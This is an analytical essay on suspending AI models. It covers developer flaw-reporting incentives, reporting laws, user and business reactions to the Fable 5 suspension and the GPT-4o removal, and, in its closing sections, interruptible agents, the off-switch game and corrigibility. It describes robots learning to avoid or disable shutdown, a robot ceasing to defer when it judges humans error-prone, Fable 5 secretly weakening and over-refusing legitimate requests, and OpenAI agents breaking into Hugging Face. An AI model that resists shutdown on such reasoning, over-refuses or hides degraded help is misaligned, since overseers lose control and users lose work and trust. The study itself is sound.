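The auctions did not remove the stigma of borrowing from the discount window. In March 2020 the eight largest US banks announced that they had borrowed there, partly to encourage others. But *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) found that stigma reappeared eight months before the bank failures of March 2023 and was still strong a year after them. Most of the banks had already left enough collateral with the Fed to borrow much of what they needed, so a lack of preparation doesn't explain the stigma.

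The same study found that banks that paid extra to avoid the window were over three times as likely to fail as other banks, while banks that used it failed less often than the typical bank. Depositors who took borrowing from it as a sign of weakness between 2014 and 2024 would therefore have been wrong. Customers of AI companies could make a similar mistake, because a developer that reports ten faults may have a worse model than one that reports none, or it may just test more.

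Officials could borrow the idea behind the auctions and ask every leading developer to submit a list of serious faults on the same day each month, even if the list is empty. They could publish the totals later, without names. No developer would stand out by reporting. But urgent faults couldn't wait for the monthly date, so developers would still need an emergency channel, and using it would still carry some stigma.

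Keeping reports confidential can prevent a panic. After the 1933 closure, New York state stopped publishing the balance sheets of the banks it regulated, while the regulator of national banks kept publishing theirs. *Information Management in Times of Crisis* (Anderson and Copeland, 2019) found that the state banks lost significantly fewer deposits that year than the national banks. The difference disappeared in 1934, after federal deposit insurance began.

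But AI users have no equivalent of deposit insurance. If a model gives bad advice and its developer keeps the problem secret, users remain exposed to it. Confidentiality is easier to defend for a jailbreak than for a fault like the flattery in GPT-4o, because publishing a jailbreak technique would help attackers, while users can guard against flattery once they know about it.

### When it pays to report a flaw

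A simple model shows what would make a developer report. Suppose it finds a serious flaw that nobody else knows about. If it tells officials, they suspend its model with probability *r*, at a cost of *L* to the developer. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability *d* that somebody else discovers the flaw. Officials then suspend the model for certain and add a penalty *P* for hiding it. The developer reports if

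$$rL \le d\,(L+P)$$

Suppose a developer loses *L* = 50 if its system is suspended, and a hidden problem has a *d* = 30% chance of being discovered. If 80% of reports lead to suspension, the developer loses 40 on average by reporting and 15 plus 30% of the penalty by hiding the problem. The penalty must therefore be at least about 83 to make reporting the better choice. If only 20% of reports lead to suspension, the average loss from reporting falls to 10, and the developer will report even without a penalty.

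| Chance that a report brings suspension | Chance of discovery | Smallest penalty that makes reporting pay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 350 |
| 80% | 30% | 83 |
| 80% | 60% | 17 |
| 20% | 30% | None |

Stigma makes reporting less attractive. Suppose the developer loses another 10 in reputation whenever the flaw becomes known, even if it reports the flaw itself. In the bottom row, it then loses 20 by reporting and 18 by hiding, so hiding would need a penalty of about 7 to make reporting the better choice. Keeping reports confidential would remove the need for that penalty.

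Large penalties can also discourage testing, because officials can't punish a developer for hiding a flaw it never found. In the second row, a developer that finds the flaw can expect to lose at least 40 whatever it does next. If it never looks, its expected loss is only 15, from the 30% chance that somebody else finds the flaw and the model goes offline. In the bottom row, where suspension is less likely, a developer that finds and reports the flaw can expect to lose 10, which is less than if it never looks. Developers have other reasons to test, such as avoiding lawsuits, but a high *r* counteracts them.

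Officials can lower *r* by giving a developer time to repair a flaw it has reported, as Maldonado's procedure would. But a developer that expects to lose only 10 over a flaw has less reason to prevent one. Officials could reduce this moral hazard by forgiving the flaw while still fining a developer that skipped obvious tests before release.

### Whether firms learn more from their own recalls

A developer that acts voluntarily may also learn more from the fault. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, found that carmakers learned more from recalls they started themselves than from recalls they were ordered to make. One explanation is that a firm that chooses a recall wants to know what went wrong, while a firm under orders may do only enough to satisfy the regulator.

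However, governments don't order recalls at random. A carmaker that finds its own defects may already be better at learning than one that waits for an order. Some firms also start a "voluntary" recall only when they expect an order. Turning an ordered recall into a voluntary one may therefore not produce the same benefit.

The AI cases fit the finding but are weak evidence for it. After choosing to roll back GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block future launches, a change to its general process. After the June order, Anthropic built a filter for one technique, but it also made broader promises about testing. It never agreed that the technique revealed a serious fault, so it may have thought it had less to learn.

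### What the June order taught people who find flaws

The June 2026 order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, not by Anthropic. This could change outside testers' behavior in several ways, some of which would improve safety more than others.

The order could encourage more outside testing. Testers learned that a finding can get a government's attention, and developers gained a reason to find flaws before anyone else. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible hacking jailbreaks. It also agreed to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In the model, more outside testing raises *d*, which makes hiding a flaw less attractive. But a new channel shows only that Anthropic wants reports, and the number of serious submissions and the speed of Anthropic's fixes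 would be better evidence that testing has increased.

The order could also discourage people from sharing what they find. Anthropic has promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, so a researcher who reports one to Anthropic may set off another suspension. A company whose products run on Claude might prefer to say nothing. Developers might also give fewer outsiders early access to their models, especially companies whose executives talk to the White House.

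OpenAI's conduct that summer is some evidence against a general chill on reporting. In July it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. In August it told the administration about Astra's possible hacking abilities. But these reports hurt OpenAI less than the suspension hurt Anthropic. A break-in at another company is hard to hide, so *d* was high, and Astra had no customers yet, so *L* was low. Reporting a serious flaw in a model that already earns the developer a lot of money would be a harder test.

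Finally, rivals might report one another to gain customers. Suppose a developer would earn $40 million if a rival's model went offline, and preparing a report costs $1 million. A report with a 5% chance of causing a suspension would be worth $2 million on average, so the developer would profit from sending officials even quite weak evidence.

Other companies' calls to officials before the June order are equally consistent with strategic reporting and honest concern. Knowing who called and what evidence they had would help distinguish the two. Amazon is a poor example of a hostile rival because it had invested in Anthropic and sold its models, so it stood to lose from a suspension.

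A report from a rival can still be true, and rivals are among the few companies with the skill to find serious flaws. Officials could discourage weak reports by reproducing each result before they act and by running the same test on the reporting company's models. A company whose models have the same flaw would then risk suspension by reporting a competitor.

### Incident-reporting laws

California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report some safety incidents. The trade publication The Paypers summarises both laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report. A first violation of the New York law can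 cost up to $1 million.

In the model, a fine of that size hardly changes whether a developer reports. Suppose a suspension costs a developer $50 million and a hidden incident has a 30% chance of discovery. With no fine, the developer reports if the chance of suspension is at most 30%. With a $1 million fine, the limit rises to 30.6%. If 80% of reports led to suspension, the fine would have to be about $83 million to make reporting worthwhile. The law may still work better than the model predicts, since many companies obey laws even when they could profit by breaking them. A company that broke this one could also face lawsuits and lose customers.

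Whistleblower protection may matter more than the fine, because an employee who knows about a hidden flaw is often the person most likely to reveal it. If protection raised the chance of discovery from 30% to 60%, the necessary fine would fall from $83 million to about $17 million.

The reporting deadlines might not have helped in June. The government's order came three days after Fable 5's release, so a developer could have complied with California's 15-day deadline without having reported anything by then. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would barely have been short enough. A jailbreak that researchers find in a test may not count as a critical incident anyway.

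Neither state can promise developers leniency from the federal government. If a report to California reached the Commerce Department, federal officials could use it to justify new export controls. Developers will be more willing to report minor or doubtful incidents if federal officials say publicly how they will treat such reports.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October the press, including Tech Times UK (*OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026), was reporting that the case might involve material shared with an outside safety organisation. A week later both sides gave their accounts publicly.

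OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say which information or policies were involved, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

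The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

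Both accounts could be partly right. An employee can have a good safety reason for talking to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to share. OpenAI also has legitimate secrets, including security details that would help an attacker. An outsider would need to see the policy and the messages to judge the dismissals fairly.

But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on who was right. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, and that at least one of them links it to his contact with an outside evaluator. If they can't tell which messages were the problem, the safest choice is to share less, which lowers *d* in the model. If *d* fell from 60% to 30%, the penalty needed to stop a developer hiding a flaw would rise from 17 to 83.

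California's whistleblower protections may not cover what employees tell a private evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing what its staff may tell evaluators without permission and who decides doubtful cases. METR and other evaluators could insist on such a rule before they agree to investigate.

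## How users respond to shutdowns and rollbacks

A developer that hides a flaw is often afraid of losing customers. Whether a shutdown drives customers away depends partly on what they infer from it about future shutdowns. A customer who returns to a repaired model may trust its safety more but be less sure that it will stay available.

### Trust in safety, trust in availability, and reliance

Trust in a model's safety is the belief that it is unlikely to harm anyone. Trust in its availability is the belief that users will still have access when they need it. Reliance is about behaviour. It depends on how much work people give the model and how much they would lose without it. A hospital with no good alternative may rely heavily on a model it doesn't trust.

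One suspension can move the two kinds of trust in opposite directions. Suppose a firm sees a 10% yearly chance of a serious fault in its AI model, which would cost it $500,000, and a 5% yearly chance of a suspension, which would cost it $1 million. The government then suspends the model, and the developer repairs it. The firm lowers its estimate for a fault to 6% but raises its estimate for another suspension to 9.5%, like the unsure person in the earlier example.

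| | Expected yearly loss from faults | Expected yearly loss from suspensions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the suspension | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| After the suspension and repair | $30,000 | $95,000 | $125,000 |
| The same, with a fallback that halves the cost of a suspension | $30,000 | $47,500 | $77,500 |

If moving to a rival would cost the firm the equivalent of $110,000 a year, the firm stays before the suspension but leaves afterwards, even though it now thinks the model is safer. If it has the fallback, it stays after the suspension too.

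Some European governments reacted to the June 2026 order in a similar way. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). It probably would not have done so if it had thought the company's models were too dangerous to use. President Macron of France asked for wider European access to models as powerful as Mythos, but suggested that Europeans would not buy American models if Washington might "flip the switch", according to the law firm Cravath (2026). Both governments wanted the technology but doubted that the United States would let them keep using it.

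### What businesses did after the suspension

Few American businesses seem to have left Anthropic. The payments company Ramp, which tracks US firms' spending on AI, found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4% in June, the month of the suspension (*Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*). The share reached 43.5% in July (*Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 43.8% in August (*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*). Ramp counts a firm as a customer however little it spends, so these figures would miss a firm that kept its subscription but moved half of its work elsewhere.

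Hammond (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

Some firms turned to open-weight models, whose weights are public. A company can run these on its own servers, so nobody else can switch them off remotely. Ramp's best available measure of this shift is the share of AI-spending businesses that use platforms offering hundreds of models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. That share rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August. It grew by about a quarter of a percentage point a month before the suspension and only slightly faster afterwards, so the suspension made little visible difference. In June, 93.2% of the businesses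 using these platforms also paid Anthropic, which suggests that they were adding suppliers rather than replacing one.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on traffic through one such platform, OpenRouter, concluded that Anthropic had lost customers because of the suspension. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% two weeks later. Over the same period, the share of the Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM models rose to 6.7%. But Anthropic's share before the launch was 19.1%, so about half of its fall only reversed the gain from launch week.

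The timing also suggests another cause. Customers looking for an emergency replacement would have started arriving on 13 June, but traffic to Z.ai's existing model was below its usual level in the three days after Fable 5 went offline. It jumped on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. The suspension may have made customers more willing to try GLM-5.2, but the launch of a cheap, capable model could explain most of the rise on its own.

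Traffic share is also a poor guide to revenue. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic handled about 12% of the text on OpenRouter but collected roughly half the money.

Fable 5 sold slowly after its return. Ramp found that in its first month back, it made up 6% of the text businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they paid. Fear of another suspension could have contributed, but Fable 5 also cost about twice as much as OpenAI's leading model. Hammond's sources thought price and performance mattered more than politics. Anthropic's own Opus 5, a cheaper model released in late July, soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending, so the customers who preferred it were evidently not avoiding Anthropic, though they might still have been avoiding the kind of model that the government suspends.

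Government rules could also reduce sales. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Hammond that data retention requirements imposed by the Trump administration had held back Fable 5's adoption. A customer put off by these requirements had not lost confidence in the model's safety or availability.

In Europe, most of the evidence is anecdotal. Executives at Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision told Reuters that they used a mix of American, Chinese and European models (Marchandon, *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). Orange said the restrictions showed why Europe needs AI that will "never be switched off on a whim". But the interviews took place within about a week of the order, and the companies said they were already using several suppliers. Renault also said it was not yet making meaningful use of the Chinese model DeepSeek.

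European firms had reasons to spread their risk before the June suspension, which gave them a vivid example of a risk many had already noticed. Gartner (2025) surveyed more than 2,500 technology executives and published the results eight months before the order. Among those outside the United States, 50% expected regional factors to change how they dealt with suppliers, compared with 31% of those inside it.

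### Why a second supplier may not be a fallback

Organisations use seven AI models on average, according to a survey by the software company F5 described in International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). Using several models may not protect a firm against a suspension. A firm that uses one supplier's model to write code and another's to answer customers may have no fallback for either job.

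Replacing a model in working software is slow. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reported on an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced a model in a system already in use. Among those that had:

- 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% that needed more than a month;
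- 13% needed almost no extra work;
- 45% saw performance drop and had to rework the software, or went back to the old model.

Fable 5 came back after 19 days, when a company that needed a month to replace it would still have been working on the replacement. A fallback is therefore useful in an emergency only if the company has built and tested it beforehand. The survey had no question about why companies had changed models, so it can't show how many changed because of the suspension.

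More businesses seem to fear a shutdown than have prepared for one. TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch* reports a survey of 1,500 British, French and German businesses. Almost three-quarters feared that a government order would cut off their access to American technology, but fewer than half had a documented and tested plan for continuing without it. The survey covered cloud and other digital services generally. Its sponsor, Proton, sells alternatives to these services, so the survey may overstate the fear, but Proton had less obvious reason to exaggerate how many businesses were prepared.

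Forrester's *Total Recall* advised companies to list every process that depends on a single model, ask suppliers which models their products contain, and test replacements in advance. It called the urge to switch to a non-American provider "understandable and wrong", because other countries also have export controls. That is a good objection to renting a foreign model over the internet, but a weaker one to using an open-weight model already on a company's own servers, since a later export ban couldn't remove the copy.

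Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested avoiding the newest models as another option. A firm that does this loses some performance but depends on models that governments have so far left alone.

Governments could reduce the need for such precautions. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger, since Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies. He wants the United States to guarantee access anyway, because the fear is already shaping European policy and making Chinese open-weight models more attractive. The EU's senior digital official asked for such guarantees in Washington that summer and did not get them. A guarantee would also have to cover what happens when a model is dangerous. If it ruled out every suspension, it would protect availability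 but reduce safety.

### Complaints about the restored model

When Fable 5 returned in July, it refused more requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes how users soon complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks.

The suspension can't explain all of these refusals. The classifier added after the suspension was aimed at hacking, while Fable 5 had restricted biology questions from the start. In a later post about the biology safeguards, Anthropic said it had started with a very broad filter to release the model sooner, and had since rewritten the rules to allow more harmless uses. Users who first ran into the biology filter in July could easily have blamed the government for it.

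Prices changed at the same time. Paying subscribers could initially spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and Anthropic planned to charge separately for it after 7 July, at double the rate for Opus 4.8, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back*. Anthropic later extended subscribers' access to 12 July. *Quantitative Analysis* found that users on Hacker News and Reddit were angry mainly at the government in mid-June and mainly at Anthropic by early July. Much of the later anger was about price, so it is weak evidence that the suspension made people think the model was unsafe or unreliable. Forum posters are also unlikely to be typical customers.

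For a user, an unnecessary refusal is like a small suspension, because the model is online but unavailable for the task at hand. If a developer makes its safeguards stricter after an emergency and they cause more of these refusals, it may regain officials' trust while its customers rely on the model less.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

The best evidence on how users feel about losing a model comes from product decisions. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. Neither removal was an emergency intervention. OpenAI could reverse the first because nobody had ordered it to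 withdraw the model to stop a serious harm.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. Two researchers read every post and agreed on categories for what users said. About 13% of posts described practical dependence, such as a business built around the model's habits. About 27% described attachment to the model as a companion, and 6% described both.

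Many users also objected to having no choice. Lai used word lists to find posts that mentioned a loss of choice and posts that demanded rights or a say in the decision. Such demands appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the others. They appeared in 51.6% of posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

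This fits the idea that people resist a change more when someone imposes it on them, but it doesn't prove it, because people who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to use words like "forced". The posts also came from only 381 accounts that protested in public, so they probably leave out most users who didn't mind the switch to GPT-5.

Earlier cases suggest that attachment to a companion can make even a partial change feel like a death. In 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. A study by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues, which Lai summarises, found that users reacted with grief and a sense of betrayal, although the app was still running. Jaime Banks found that when the companion service Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. Lai saw few such attempts among GPT-4o's defenders, many of whom thought their companion could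 exist only in that model.

Business customers can protect themselves by moving some work to another supplier, which rarely attracts attention. Users who believe their AI companion can't be moved to another service can only protest. A developer may therefore overlook a loss of business trust if it relies on counting complaints, and overlook people in distress if it watches only its sales.

Attachment could also hinder a real emergency intervention. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of the claims behind the #keep4o campaign, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. GPT-4o is an uncomfortable example because OpenAI had rolled back one version of it for flattering users a few months before the campaign. The users most affected by such a fault may also be the most opposed to fixing it.

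The August reversal may have taught users that protest works. Suppose a user keeps the tally from the earlier example, but counts reversals and refusals instead of suspensions. With no prior knowledge, the user starts with one of each and puts the chance that a protest succeeds at 50%. This estimate rises to two in three after August and returns to 50% after the retirement in February. Wu collected 61,846 posts under the hashtag up to the end of March 2026, so many people kept trying. This is consistent with users having learned from the August reversal, but people who had lost something they valued might have kept posting anyway. A comparison with protests against developers that had never reversed a removal would help separate these explanations.

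If users expect reversals, they have less reason to prepare for a replacement. That would make a later emergency suspension more disruptive, and officials more reluctant to order one.

### What vaccine pauses did to trust

Regulators have more experience stopping medicines than AI systems. On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after six women developed a rare, severe kind of blood clot. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses. The agencies ended the pause ten days later and added a warning about the clots.

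In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe fell from 52% before the pause to 37% just after it. Confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines barely changed. The effect on overall vaccination is harder to judge. The number of doses given each day peaked around the time of the pause and then fell, but many of the people most eager to be vaccinated had already received a dose, and Johnson & Johnson supplied only a small share of the total.

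Several European countries had suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine in March over similar fears, and most resumed using it within days. YouGov found soon afterwards that 55% of Germans and 61% of French people thought it unsafe, up by 15 and 18 percentage points since February. In Britain, which did not suspend it, 77% still thought it safe. Britain is an imperfect comparison because the vaccine was developed there and millions of Britons had already received it. The news about clots would also have worried people in Germany and France if their governments had done nothing, so the polls measure the combined effect of the news and the suspensions.

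The vaccine polls suggest that a short pause can damage trust in one product but not in its rivals, and that the lost trust doesn't return as soon as the pause ends. Both could apply to AI when a fault threatens the user, as bad medical advice would. A jailbreak mostly threatens other people, so a customer who uses Fable 5 to write software has little reason to feel less safe. Customers can also see from daily use whether an AI model works for them, whereas someone deciding on a vaccine has to rely more on experts.

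Doubt about whether an AI product will stay available probably spreads to other AI products more easily than distrust of one vaccine spread to others. A clot linked to one vaccine gives little reason to doubt a vaccine of a different type, whereas a government that has suspended one American model has shown that it can suspend others.

### False alarms

An intervention that turns out to be unnecessary may also weaken the response to the next one. For example, roughly seven in ten tornado warnings in the United States are not followed by a tornado in the area they cover, and forecasters worry that people will stop taking shelter.

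Suppose a user loses 20 units by obeying a warning and 100 by ignoring a real one. It makes sense to obey if the chance that the warning is real is above 20%. A user who begins with a tally of one real warning and one false one puts that chance at 50%. After three more false alarms the estimate is 20%, and after a fourth it is about 17%, so the user ignores the fifth warning and is unprotected if it is real.

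Users can't ignore the suspension of a model that runs on its developer's computers, because it stops working. False alarms matter more when safety depends on users' cooperation, such as when a developer asks people to delete a downloaded model, install a repaired version or stop using a model for medical questions. People who accept Anthropic's tests will probably consider the June order a false alarm, and some may take a similar request from the government less seriously.

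False alarms affect trust in availability differently from trust in official warnings. A company that thinks the June order was groundless has no reason to feel safe from the next one, since being careful would not prevent it. It may take official warnings less seriously and still spend more on a backup. Spending on backups therefore doesn't show that customers believe what officials say about danger.

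### Whether a stop mechanism makes users careless

Users may check a model's work less if they believe someone will switch it off when it goes wrong. Economists have argued about this kind of effect since 1975, when Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Later research generally found that seat belts still save lives. There seem to be no comparable studies of how AI users behave when they know a kill switch exists.

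A stop mechanism protects people only after someone notices the fault. Suppose a faulty model has a 1% chance each day of seriously misleading a user who doesn't check its answers, and checking prevents 80% of these errors. Suppose also that the fault lasts 30 days without a stop mechanism.

| User | How long the fault lasts | Chance of being seriously misled |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check | 30 days | 26% |
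| Checks | 30 days | 6% |
| Doesn't check | 10 days | 10% |
| Doesn't check | 3 days | 3% |
| Checks | 3 days | 0.6% |

Users who no longer check a model's output because a stop mechanism exists are still better off if the mechanism works within three days. If it takes ten, they would have been safer without it, checking the output as they used to. OpenAI began restoring the earlier GPT-4o three days after it finished releasing an update that made the model flatter users, but that fault was fairly easy to notice. If a model made subtle errors in legal documents, they might go unnoticed for months.

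Users may also become careless about availability. A company that saw Fable 5 return after 19 days may assume that every suspension will be short and not arrange a backup. The low number of tested continuity plans in the Proton survey is consistent with this, but many businesses without one may never have thought about needing it.

### Notice, explanation and fallback

A good fallback helps users whether or not the intervention was justified, and it limits the damage when there is no time for notice. But it has to do the particular job that users need. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that the security specialists who wanted Fable 5 back thought losing it would weaken people who defend computer systems. GPT-4o's most attached users did not see a more capable model as a substitute.

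Notice gives users time to prepare, but it may not persuade them to accept the decision. The protests over GPT-4o continued after OpenAI gave two weeks' warning. Marshall's figures suggest that many businesses need more than two weeks to replace a model, and that more than a third need over a month. The 60 days' notice Anthropic gives before scheduled retirements would be enough for many of them. An emergency order can't wait that long, but officials could announce in advance when a suspension will end or when they will next review it, so that customers know whether a replacement is worth building.

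A dispute just before the June order showed the value of an explanation. Fable 5 had a safeguard that made it less helpful with requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised, saying "we made the wrong tradeoff". It told Fortune (2026) that it would now visibly send such requests to Opus 4.8 and give software developers a reason. The programmer Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether.

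His reaction is reasonable. Explaining an unwanted restriction won't make users like it, but it tells them which answers they can trust. If a model may be secretly weakening its answers, users have to doubt all of them. Similarly, users who know about a rollback to an older model can check its work more carefully or wait.

Developers could use shutdown rehearsals with some of their customers to measure how much advance notice and a specific reason help. They could randomly choose half of these customers to receive a day's notice and a specific reason, and send the rest only a general message. They could then compare how many in each group checked the fallback's answers, bought a backup or left over the next few months, which would show effects on behaviour that surveys of trust can't.

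## How AI models respond to past and expected shutdowns

Taking a model offline doesn't change its weights, so Fable 5, unlike its customers, could not remember in July 2026 that it had been taken offline in June. A shutdown can still affect how AI models behave if it interrupts a model's training, if the training text of later models describes it, or if a developer or user tells a model about it during a conversation.

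No study appears to have measured the effect of a real shutdown on later models through any of these channels. The evidence comes from mathematical models of simple learners, small language models trained on invented text, and simulated shutdowns.

### Interruptions during training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, so an interruption that prevents the system from getting a reward can change what it learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, an operator shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average. A robot that counts interruptions in its returns will learn to stay indoors, although its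 owners would rather have the boxes brought in. A more capable system might learn to disable the shutdown button.

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in the world around it. When the operator presses the button, the robot has to follow a substitute policy, such as standing still. The learning rule must then ignore what the robot did under that policy.

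Some learning rules already do. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, both move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Here *r* is the reward the system has just received, *s*′ is its new situation, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the estimated value of the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the estimated value of the action the system actually takes next.

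Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced shutdown is worth 0. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning values the trip at 1 however often the operator intervenes, because carrying a box is still the best available action. Sarsa averages over what actually happens next and gets 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong's "Safe Sarsa" corrects this by updating its estimate after an interruption with an action the robot's own policy would have chosen, not the one the operator forced.

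"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a learner as safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't stop it from approaching the best behaviour for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again. A practical drawback is that the proofs require the interruption button to fail sometimes early in training, because constant interruptions would prevent the learner from exploring. The chance of failure shrinks towards zero as training continues.

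It is also unclear whether the result applies to today's AI models. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every learning method could be adapted so easily, particularly policy search, which adjusts a system's behaviour directly. Reinforcement learning for language models is usually a form of policy search.

Indifference to interruptions also has a drawback. The robot keeps going out in the rain, and the operator has to keep fetching it. This is acceptable if the robot isn't at fault. But if a developer stops a model because it did something harmful, the developer wants the model to learn to avoid the harm but not the stop. A safely interruptible learner learns nothing from the stop itself, so the developer has to penalise the harmful action separately.

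A scheduled stop differs from an emergency one because the system should prepare for it, for example by not starting a job it can't finish. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled stops might need a completely different solution. So a method that teaches a model to ignore emergency interventions may be wrong for planned retirements.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its robot pays attention to a shutdown because the shutdown is evidence that the human thinks the robot's plan is bad.

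The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can take an action without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the human judges perfectly, they will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so letting them decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

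If the human makes the wrong decision at rate *ε*, she sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes lets a bad one through. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6\,(1-\varepsilon)\times 10 \;-\; 0.4\,\varepsilon\times 10 \;=\; 6 - 10\varepsilon$$

This is more than 2 only when *ε* is below 0.4. With equal gains and losses, a robot that thinks its action is probably good should defer only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A more confident robot will therefore tolerate less human error.

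| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot that is certain its action is good has a reason to bypass any human who might make a mistake. People would sometimes want it to. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

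In this game, mistaken shutdowns weaken the case for accepting the next one. Suppose the robot in the top row estimates *ε* from a record of ten human decisions, three of them wrong. It puts the error rate at 30% and defers. If the next two decisions are also wrong, the estimate rises to 5 in 12, or about 42%, and the robot stops deferring. The type of mistake also matters. If the human errs only by blocking good actions, deferring is worthwhile until she blocks two-thirds of them.

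The robot has no reason to defer to a shutdown that has nothing to do with its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike. If the human in the example decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1 and acting is worth 2. Similarly, if an authority suspends models only because they are powerful, the suspension gives no information about whether a particular action was good. Real language models may not reason like this robot, but the game shows that a system designed to defer because human decisions are informative would do so only if those decisions were fairly accurate.

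### Corrigibility

Critics of this approach would prefer that a system's acceptance of shutdown not depend on such a calculation. In 2015, Soares and colleagues described a "corrigible" system, one that lets people correct it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four requirements. The system must tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, must tend to repair broken safety measures, and must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

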